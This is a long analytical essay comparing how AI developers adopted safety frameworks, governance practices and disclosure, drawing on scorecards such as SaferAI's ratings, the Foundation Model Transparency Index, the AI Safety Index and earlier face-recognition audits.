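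Developers have selfish reasons to take part, much as chemical companies did to prevent explosions. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so each member gains from an early warning. They also cooperate against commercial threats. A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum* relays Bloomberg's April 2026 report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese developers who train models on the outputs of American models. None of this gives a company much reason to adopt a precaution that mainly protects the public, such as delaying a profitable model.

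The Forum's published functions do not include inspecting members, grading them or punishing those that lag. It would also be badly placed to do so, because its members pay for it and their representatives sit on its board. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits the penalties that companies in an industry can impose on one another. A body of six AI companies could run into those limits if it punished a rival for releasing a model too soon.

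It is also uncertain whether AI developers share a common fate. A serious accident at one company could bring strict laws for all of them, but they don't share the cost of an accident as nuclear operators do. Some also gain when the public can tell developers apart, so a rival's scandal might help a company known for caution, such as Anthropic. The safest AI developer may therefore do better by standing out from the weakest than by rescuing it, as nuclear operators had good reason to do for their weakest member.

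### A plan for a stronger body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning something closer to INPO. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under government supervision. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, with standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

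As planned in September, the new body would have no government oversight, and its enforcement powers were undefined. The companies had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. FINRA, by contrast, answers to a federal agency, and the NRC regulates the plants that INPO evaluates. Graham Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Legal duties in California and the European Union could put some of the missing pressure on companies.

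Smaller developers worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere scored lowest of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' comparison, so it has an interest in resisting outside standards. But the complaint has some merit, because expensive tests designed by the largest companies could keep smaller ones out of the market without making anyone safer.

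The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relaying a report by The Information, says the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers might come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, but the planners had not decided the membership rules. If joining stays voluntary, a developer that dislikes the tests can stay out, and it won't lose its insurance as a nuclear operator would.

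## How AI safety frameworks spread after 2023

Unlike chemical companies and nuclear operators, which signed up to standards written by a shared body, AI developers wrote their safety frameworks separately. Anthropic's came first, in September 2023, and 18 months later twelve companies had one. Anthropic often cites this spread as evidence that a race to the top works. It is the strongest case for publicity in AI, so it is the fairest test of whether laggards copy the substance of good practice.

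### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic's policy of 19 September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. In its announcement, Anthropic said it hoped other leading companies would adopt the same standard and then compete to solve safety problems.

OpenAI was the first to follow, releasing a test version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Google DeepMind published its framework before the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish frameworks, and METR noted that August that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had a detailed one. By March 2025, METR (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

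| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| 26 September 2023 | METR publishes a guide to such policies |
| 27 October 2023 | The British government publishes safety policies it had requested from leading companies |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework |
| By 21 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at Seoul to publish frameworks |
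| February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework, and the Seoul deadline arrives |
| March 2025 | METR counts twelve frameworks |
| December 2025 | METR still counts twelve |

The other nine were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, though Magic and NVIDIA signed late.

Twenty companies have signed. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Two other signatories took narrower steps, with IBM summarising its existing practices and Samsung publishing a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still had no published framework, and it urged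 Mistral to publish a full one.

### Anthropic's verdict and the 17-month objection

In a February 2026 review, Anthropic credited its policy with making the company build stronger safeguards, encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months", and providing principles that helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic also admitted a failure. It had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together. But its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't argue that the risk is low, and the tests are too weak to show that it is high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

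A company that admits its failures is more believable when it claims successes. Still, Anthropic's evidence that it influenced its rivals is that they acted after it did. "A few months" also describes OpenAI's delay better than Google DeepMind's, which may have been as long as eight months.

Adler objected that Meta took 17 months. His April 2025 post *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* distinguished between creating pressure to be safer and making sure that nobody acts unsafely. Competition can create that pressure quite well when customers notice the problem. For example, after complaints about an untrustworthy model, an AI company's chief executive promised fixes on a Sunday, some of them for the same day. Customers rarely complain like that about a missing safety framework. Adler also credited Anthropic with never having claimed, as far as he knew, that a race to the top would be enough.

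Seventeen months is a long delay in an industry that releases new models every few months. Meta published its framework in February 2025, the month of the deadline it had agreed to in Seoul, and that commitment explains the timing better than the example of a policy that had been public since 2023.

### Other reasons to publish a framework

Anthropic didn't invent the idea. METR, then named ARC Evals, had been developing it with several parties, and Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which appeared a week after Anthropic's policy, the evaluator listed five things a good policy should contain:

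- limits, meaning the dangerous abilities that would make it unsafe to continue
- protections against those dangers
- evaluations that would give early warning
- a response, including a pause if protections were not ready
- accountability, so that outsiders could check whether the company kept its word

METR thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and OpenAI's framework appeared less than three months later. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic or taken up METR's idea directly. Anthropic's policy probably helped METR's cause, because a proposal is harder to dismiss as impractical once a leading company has adopted it.

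Government was also involved almost from the beginning. In September 2023 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to describe their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, starting with "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic answered in a letter dated 5 October. OpenAI first described its planned framework in its answer of 26 October, which was subtitled "An Update for the UK AI Safety Summit" and is summarised in AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023).

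The British request also allows a rough comparison among the seven companies that answered it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The six besides Anthropic could all read its policy, and a minister had asked each of them about their own. By the Seoul summit, eight months after Anthropic launched its policy, only two of them, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs after signing a promise with a deadline, and Inflection never did. An example and a polite request were apparently enough for two of the six, while three more needed a firmer commitment.

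At the Seoul summit, the companies agreed to define the risks they would find intolerable. In extreme cases, according to the UK Government, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to publish their thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. Between the two summits, the number of frameworks rose from three to about twelve. OpenAI, which already had a framework, reported its progress around the time of the French summit in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

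The deadline prompted companies to publish documents, but good ones came more slowly. xAI met it with a draft and published the final version only in August 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged about a week after the summit that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Ten months later, six signatories had still published nothing, and no government had penalised them. Signing may also reflect a company's existing willingness more than it creates any, since a company that intends to ignore the subject can decline to sign, as Alibaba and DeepSeek did.

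New laws can't explain most of the first twelve frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European code of practice now call for such documents, but METR's total was the same in December 2025 as in March. Companies may have anticipated the laws, since METR's guide mentions that a California state senator was already discussing responsible scaling in September 2023. Law does explain some newer documents. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the Californian and European rules.

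Legal deadlines may also have prompted revisions. Dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) show that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind all issued new versions between April and September 2025. The institute's 2026 index notes that these five companies published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

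The example's influence is hard to separate from other causes because the example also worked through governments. In the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, officials recommended that companies decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify, and when to slow down or pause, and added that several companies were already doing this. The Seoul commitments then asked for much the same thing. Anthropic and METR seem to have shown officials what to ask for, and the officials gave slower companies a reason to act. The companies at Seoul might have promised something vaguer without the example, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft might still have no frameworks if the Seoul commitments had not been made.

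### What the companies copied

If companies were copying, their texts should resemble each other, and in places they do. METR placed their descriptions of dangerous biological abilities side by side. Several companies define the danger by who could make a weapon with the model's help:

| Company | Whom the model would help | To do what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it |
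| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Microsoft | A moderately skilled person, such as someone with a science education | Develop and deliver a known threat of the same four kinds |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional severe harm in set scenarios |
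| Meta | People with low or moderate skill | Make known weapons of medium impact |

The similarity is strongest in the first four rows. It doesn't show who copied whom, because these are the 2025 texts and each company had written or revised its own knowing what the others' said. The companies may also have drawn on the same experts. Biologists were warning in 2023 that language models could remove some of the obstacles that had stopped earlier weapons programmes, and a threshold about beginners follows naturally from that warning.

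Unusual phrases and numbers are better evidence of influence. METR used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. The phrase also appears among the risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, and in the framework of Magic, a small American developer. This points to METR's influence, whether it reached OpenAI directly or through Anthropic, which had thanked METR for its help on this subject.

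The framework of Naver, the South Korean internet company, calls for testing models every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold. Anthropic's original policy also had a three-month interval and a factor of six, but it used the six as a safety margin. Tests were supposed to give warning early enough that a model could be scaled up sixfold before it became dangerous. Naver may have arrived at both numbers independently, but that seems unlikely.

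Anthropic later dropped or doubted the numbers that Naver may have borrowed. In October 2024, it extended the interval between tests to six months because the shorter one encouraged rushed tests. It also admitted that nobody could yet predict the sixfold margin with confidence. Anthropic published its reasons, so other companies could have learned from them, but a company that had already written its framework would have had to go back and look for them.

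Most frameworks share a basic structure. Nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous abilities, eleven promise to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and nine explain when the company will run tests. Cohere's framework has a similar title but deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. It also sets no conditions for halting the development or release of a model, although Cohere had promised at Seoul to do both in extreme cases.

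Companies copied much less of what would limit their managers' freedom. When SaferAI examined the frameworks, eight of the twelve had nothing comparable to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also lets employees report breaches of the policy anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. Eight companies scored 10% or less on encouraging staff to speak up. Both provisions had been on Anthropic's website and neither requires a scientific breakthrough, but they do require executives to accept that an employee might stop or embarrass them.

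This fits what happened with the KLD ratings, where companies made the cheap improvements. A company can spend almost nothing to write down a threshold for a danger that hasn't arrived, but an officer with a veto can block a product launch.

### Filters against biological-weapons help

Two narrower practices show how an example might spread when following it requires a company to build something. Anthropic said in its 2023 policy that it would not release a sufficiently dangerous model if expert testers could still get it to help with catastrophic misuse. In October 2024 Anthropic described how it planned to meet that standard. Smaller AI models called classifiers would read users' requests and the main model's answers as they appeared, and block dangerous ones. Slower monitoring would look for anything the classifiers missed, a rapid-response process would deal with new jailbreaks, and vetted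 organisations could have looser restrictions. Anthropic said it was sharing the plan partly to help organisations working on similar systems.

Anthropic switched the filters on for its relevant models in May 2025. In April, OpenAI had updated its framework with three aims for safeguards against misuse: resisting jailbreaks, monitoring use, and limiting risky abilities to trusted users. These overlap with Anthropic's plan from six months before that update. In July 2025, OpenAI activated biological safeguards, including automated monitors, for its ChatGPT agent.

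The order of events is consistent with copying, but the two companies faced the same problem at nearly the same time. OpenAI had warned in early 2025 that its deep research tool was "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, so it needed a filter regardless of what Anthropic did. OpenAI probably began work before Anthropic's filters went live, since two months is a short time to build such a system, though it could have read Anthropic's plan. In its 2026 review, Anthropic listed the spread of these filters among its successes, but it attributed them only to "some companies" and named none.

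Filters like Anthropic's run on the developer's own servers, so they protect a model only when users reach it through the developer. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filters. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral, the companies in the institute's index that have no framework, all release models with downloadable weights. They couldn't protect those models by copying Anthropic's filters, even if they wanted to.

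### Published rules for model behaviour

Developers have also published documents describing how their models should behave. In May 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a list of principles that it used in training. Anthropic said it had borrowed some of them from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow. OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024.

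Anthropic's borrowing from DeepMind is the clearest acknowledged case between rival developers in the record. DeepMind had published usable rules in a research paper, without presenting itself as a model for the industry. OpenAI's document has the same purpose as Anthropic's but is structured differently, and much of it concerns whose instructions the model should follow when the company, an app's developer and a user disagree. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, or to public arguments at the time about what chatbots should refuse to say.

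Publishing a model's rules and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) hasn't become universal. Three years after Anthropic's first constitution, the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index still treated the practice as something that set Anthropic apart.

### How far the frameworks fall short of one another

SaferAI's study, by Stelling and colleagues, is the most detailed measure of how much good practice has spread. The researchers divided their 65 criteria among four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (putting protections in place) and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, with "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, two others checked the scores, and the team published its reasons with quotations. Anthropic's scores are for its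 May 2025 policy, before the 2026 rewrite.

Sorting the scores by date gives a result that the overall range of 8% to 34% hides:

| When the company published | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% | 29% |
| After the Seoul summit | G42 24%, Meta 21%, Microsoft 18%, Amazon 18%, xAI 16%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% | 16% |

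Companies that wrote a safety framework before promising one produced much fuller ones, on average, than companies that promised first. Three early companies are too few to prove much, and one of them, Google DeepMind, scored lower than two of the later companies. The early companies also had longer to revise their frameworks and more dangerous models to worry about. Still, the gap is what one would expect if the later companies were mainly meeting an obligation. G42, which scored highest of the later companies, had help from SaferAI.

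The gap between the median framework's 18% and the peer ceiling of 54% varied a great deal by area:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points | Highest single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 | Anthropic, 49% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 | Anthropic, 41% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 | OpenAI, 32% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | 22 | OpenAI, 28% |

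Governance has the widest gap by far. Because the four areas count equally, a company with median scores could raise its overall score from 18% to about 32%, nearly level with Anthropic, by adopting its peers' best governance provisions and changing nothing else.

A developer seeking to improve its safety governance could copy practices from other companies. OpenAI has an advisory group that reviews safety evidence and a board committee that can reverse management's decisions. G42 has a risk committee and promises yearly outside audits. Microsoft names the executives responsible for particular risks, and NVIDIA runs regular safety drills. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have used similar arrangements for decades, which supports Stelling and colleagues' suggestion that the problem in governance is getting developers to adopt existing practices.

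Companies have less to adopt from one another in risk analysis. No framework scored above 10% for setting numerical limits on how often its safeguards may fail, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Protections against losing control of a model had a median score of 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Closing these gaps seems to depend more on developing new practices than on copying existing ones. Companies have more to copy in security against theft, where the peer ceiling was 74%, compared with 40% for safeguards on released models, probably because they can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity.

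The distinction is useful, but a low peer ceiling doesn't prove that nobody knows what to do. It can reflect an unsolved scientific problem, but also an easy practice that every company avoids or one that its inventor has dropped. All twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, though that promise would be easy to draft. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a team to look for new kinds of risk, an area where no framework now scores above 10%. When every company avoids an easy practice, campaigners have no example to publicize and would have to ask for something no competitor does.

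Some of the governance gap may also come from incomplete documentation. Microsoft and Amazon scored 25% and 21% on governance, even though large public companies have plenty of auditors and committees. They may have left these out of their frameworks, or never extended them to AI risks. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't measure the quality of a provision. A company gets the same credit for having a danger threshold whether the threshold is sensible or far too high.

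There is very little evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented theirs, OpenAI as still doing so, and Google DeepMind and Meta as unclear. The favourable entries relied on the companies' own survey answers. Eight months later, the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

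xAI's answer may still have been accurate. Its framework scored 5% for treating risks, the lowest of the twelve, and on protecting its models from theft it offered little beyond a statement that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". A company can carry out a framework like that in full without changing very much.

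## What AI developers did after being scored in public

Several groups of researchers have publicly scored AI developers more than once. Within the AI industry, these repeat scores are the most direct test of the premise that a company that visibly lags has a reason to improve.

### The face-recognition audits

The clearest case dates from May 2017, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which called its program Face++. The test photographs included many more women and dark-skinned people than the usual test sets. The programs made very few mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but the worst one misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women.

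Buolamwini and Gebru disclosed their results much as security researchers disclose a software flaw. They sent the companies their paper privately in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published it with the names included in February 2018. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190.

Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They added Amazon and a small face-recognition company called Kairos, neither of which the first audit had covered. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each program's error rate on the group it served worst and its error rate on the group it served best:

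| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

All three named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group they had served worst. Megvii said the least in public about the audit, at least in English, but still closed most of its gap. A Chinese company can evidently respond to an embarrassing result published in the United States.

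Amazon and Kairos had gaps like those the named companies started with. This is evidence against strong spillover, since six months of news coverage had warned every seller of such programs and described the problem. Kairos had publicly replied to the audit, and its founder spoke of a personal connection to the issue, but its program still misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

This evidence is weak, though. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so either might have improved from something worse. Buolamwini and Raji also didn't choose them at random, but picked Amazon because police were using its technology and Kairos because it had joined the debate. IBM's remaining gap is closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's, so the results don't divide neatly between companies that had been named and those that hadn't.

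The evidence that the audit caused the changes is unusually strong for the named companies, because IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions. They also had an easy way to respond. The companies attributed the problem largely to unrepresentative training data, and fixing it improved the programs for everyone, cutting overall error by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. A company whose customers pay for accuracy has a commercial reason to fix such a fault once someone points it out, whereas delaying a profitable model has no such benefit.

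Buolamwini and Gebru's photographs were not public, so the companies couldn't train their programs on them, but the improvement was still narrow. A later American government study tested whether 189 programs could tell if two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident. Buolamwini and Raji measured an error rate of 17%.

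IBM's response also did some harm. To make its training data more varied, it collected photos of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people in them. The biggest change in conduct came later, under much wider pressure. After the racial justice protests of June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to the police.

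### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators of what a developer discloses, such as the wages it pays its data labelers or the energy it used in training. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a company could score well by describing a dangerous model frankly.

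| | October 2023 | May 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Lowest score | 25 or less | 33 | 14 |
| Companies that wrote their own report, as a share of those asked | Not asked | 74% | 30% |

The average transparency score rose by 21 points in about six months between 2023 and 2024, on the same 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that all eight developers scored in both years improved, by an average of 19 points.

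Three developers made most of the gains. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, rose 50 points, from 25 to 75. BigCode, a research project backed by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, scored 32 points more than a different Hugging Face project had in 2023. Amazon gained 29 points. The other five developers gained about eight points on average, with OpenAI gaining one.

AI21 Labs and Amazon were two of the three weakest companies in 2023, so their gains suggest that publicity may have helped some of the lowest scorers. But the third, Inflection, declined to take part in 2024, as did Cohere, and Amazon was still second from last after its large gain.

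However, the researchers had also changed their method. In 2023 they searched the internet for each company's disclosures. In 2024 they asked each company to write a report against the 100 indicators, and allowed it to include facts it had never published. On average, companies supplied new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without those points the average would have been about 44, seven points higher than in 2023. Some of that increase may have come from better searching, since a company can find its own disclosures more easily than outside researchers can.

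The six companies scored for the first time in 2024 averaged 57.5, only about a point below the eight that had also been scored in 2023. If a bad public score had been the main cause of improvement, the eight should have been well ahead. The newcomers might have prepared by reading the 2023 results, which would count as spillover. But most of the increase came from answers given during the 2024 process, in which every company got the same questions. The simpler explanation is that scores rose because the researchers asked for information and willing companies provided it.

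Asking companies for information still led some of them to change what they published. During the scoring, AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model being scored, and Stability AI substantially revised one of its own. Two developers disclosed the carbon emissions from training their models. The researchers spent weeks emailing and video-calling the companies about what would satisfy each indicator, which is closer to the coaching that Michigan's hospitals received than to a newspaper ranking. Some companies said they took part because their customers had asked how transparent their products were.

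Companies mostly disclosed what was easy. Twelve of the 14 described their models' risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five met the standard for evaluating unintentional harm, and only four met it for deliberate misuse. The score for data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies said they used no outside workers. That disclosure is useful, but it didn't raise anyone's pay. Disclosure about access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Some companies told the researchers they feared lawsuits or wanted to protect trade secrets. Others didn't have the information, or couldn't get lawyers, engineers and executives to agree on releasing it.

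Interviews are better than scores for showing whether an index caused a change. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's study of a different index, which ranked 26 technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the raters' internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Similar interviews at AI developers would be more useful than another round of scores.

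### Why the average fell in 2025

The average dropped to 40.69 in 2025, nearly back to where it began. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had rewritten the indicators for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and the new ones are stricter. For example, a company has to name the five main sources for each way it acquires training data.

The researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and the last two got 14 points each. The share of contacted companies that wrote their own reports fell from 14 of 19 in 2024 to seven of 23 in 2025. The researchers gathered the evidence themselves for another six companies in 2025. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so the drop in participation lowered the average.

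It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from companies becoming less open. Among companies scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Mistral and Anthropic didn't submit reports in 2025, which may explain part of their losses. Meta and OpenAI did, so harder indicators or less openness must explain theirs. Some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM improved despite the harder indicators, rising from near the average in 2024 to 95, the highest score in the index's history.

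All five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the researchers scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may want documentation before they buy, while people who use chatbots at home rarely ask for it.

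Openness is also riskier for the leading developers. They have the most valuable secrets, and a list of training data can help people who want to sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Five companies are too few to tell whether they cluster in the middle because they fear scoring lowest or because their lawyers give them the same advice.

The later rankings are worrying for anyone who hopes that public scores will keep pushing companies to improve. Of the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second from last in 2025. If companies only care about staying off the bottom, one that is comfortably ahead can disclose less each year without much embarrassment. The worst performers in 2025 could still respond in later editions, but xAI had already declined to write a report in 2024.

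### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than disclosure. In the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. They used public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey they sent to the companies.

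Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards, so every company could get an A. Each expert graded the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas. A score of 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C and zero is an F.

The first edition, in December 2024, covered six companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai (Hardin, 2024, *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures*). Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F, according to the United Nations University article *AI Safety Alert Tech Giants Fail Crucial Safety Test*. A second edition followed in July 2025.

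By the third edition, in December 2025, all five of those companies had better grades. Anthropic and OpenAI had a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). That could reflect real improvement, fuller documents or more lenient graders. The third and fourth editions make a cleaner comparison, because the institute kept 35 indicators, added two, and used almost the same panel:

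| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | |

The top three companies' scores barely changed, while the average for the other five companies rated both times fell from 1.08 to 0.84. The lowest score among these eight fell from 0.98 to 0.47. In December, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) described a growing divide between the top performers and the "stragglers", and that divide was wider seven months later.

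In December 2025, *Fortune* named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in the headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) as having some of the worst grades. By July, Meta had made the only gain in the table, and DeepSeek and xAI had the largest falls.

Letter grades make small changes look larger than they are. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, which could happen if one expert marked slightly more harshly. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to explain that way, but they may partly reflect missing evidence. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's 2026 survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not this one, and its information-sharing grade fell from C to D.

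Companies also lost marks for silence in risk assessment, where Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all fell from the D range to an F. The reviewers said these companies offered little or nothing to assess. On governance, they disagreed about how to treat a lack of evidence. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there either. Some of the apparent decline could therefore come from experts losing patience with companies that publish nothing.

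### How far to trust the grades

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims or easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. It doesn't grade spending on protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

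Comparing companies across countries is also difficult because Chinese companies work under binding rules on matters such as security assessments and content labelling, and make fewer voluntary promises than American ones. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to make the comparison fairer.

Another problem is that the institute doing the rating also campaigns. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Two of 37 indicators can't move a score much, but they make it easy for a company that dislikes its grade to argue that it lost marks for disagreeing with the grader, much as low-scoring Wisconsin hospitals disputed the data behind their reports.

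The index may still rank the companies reasonably well. Its top three match those of other raters fairly well, and minor disputes over indicators would not close the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33. The index is much less useful for judging whether a particular company is getting safer.

### Better disclosure and safer conduct

Meta is the best example of a low-scoring developer that may have improved because of publicity. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-, for information sharing from D- to D+, and for risk assessment and governance from D to D+. The reviewers praised its fuller account of how its models might cause harm and its programme that pays outsiders for finding catastrophic flaws. They also noted that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a change of leadership. Either the new leadership or approaching legal deadlines could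 explain the improvement, even if Meta's F in 2024 had no effect.

Over the same period, Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. The two grades aren't strictly comparable because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use. But the reviewers cited a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. Meta's better marks in other areas were mainly for what it wrote and tested, rather than for what its products did.

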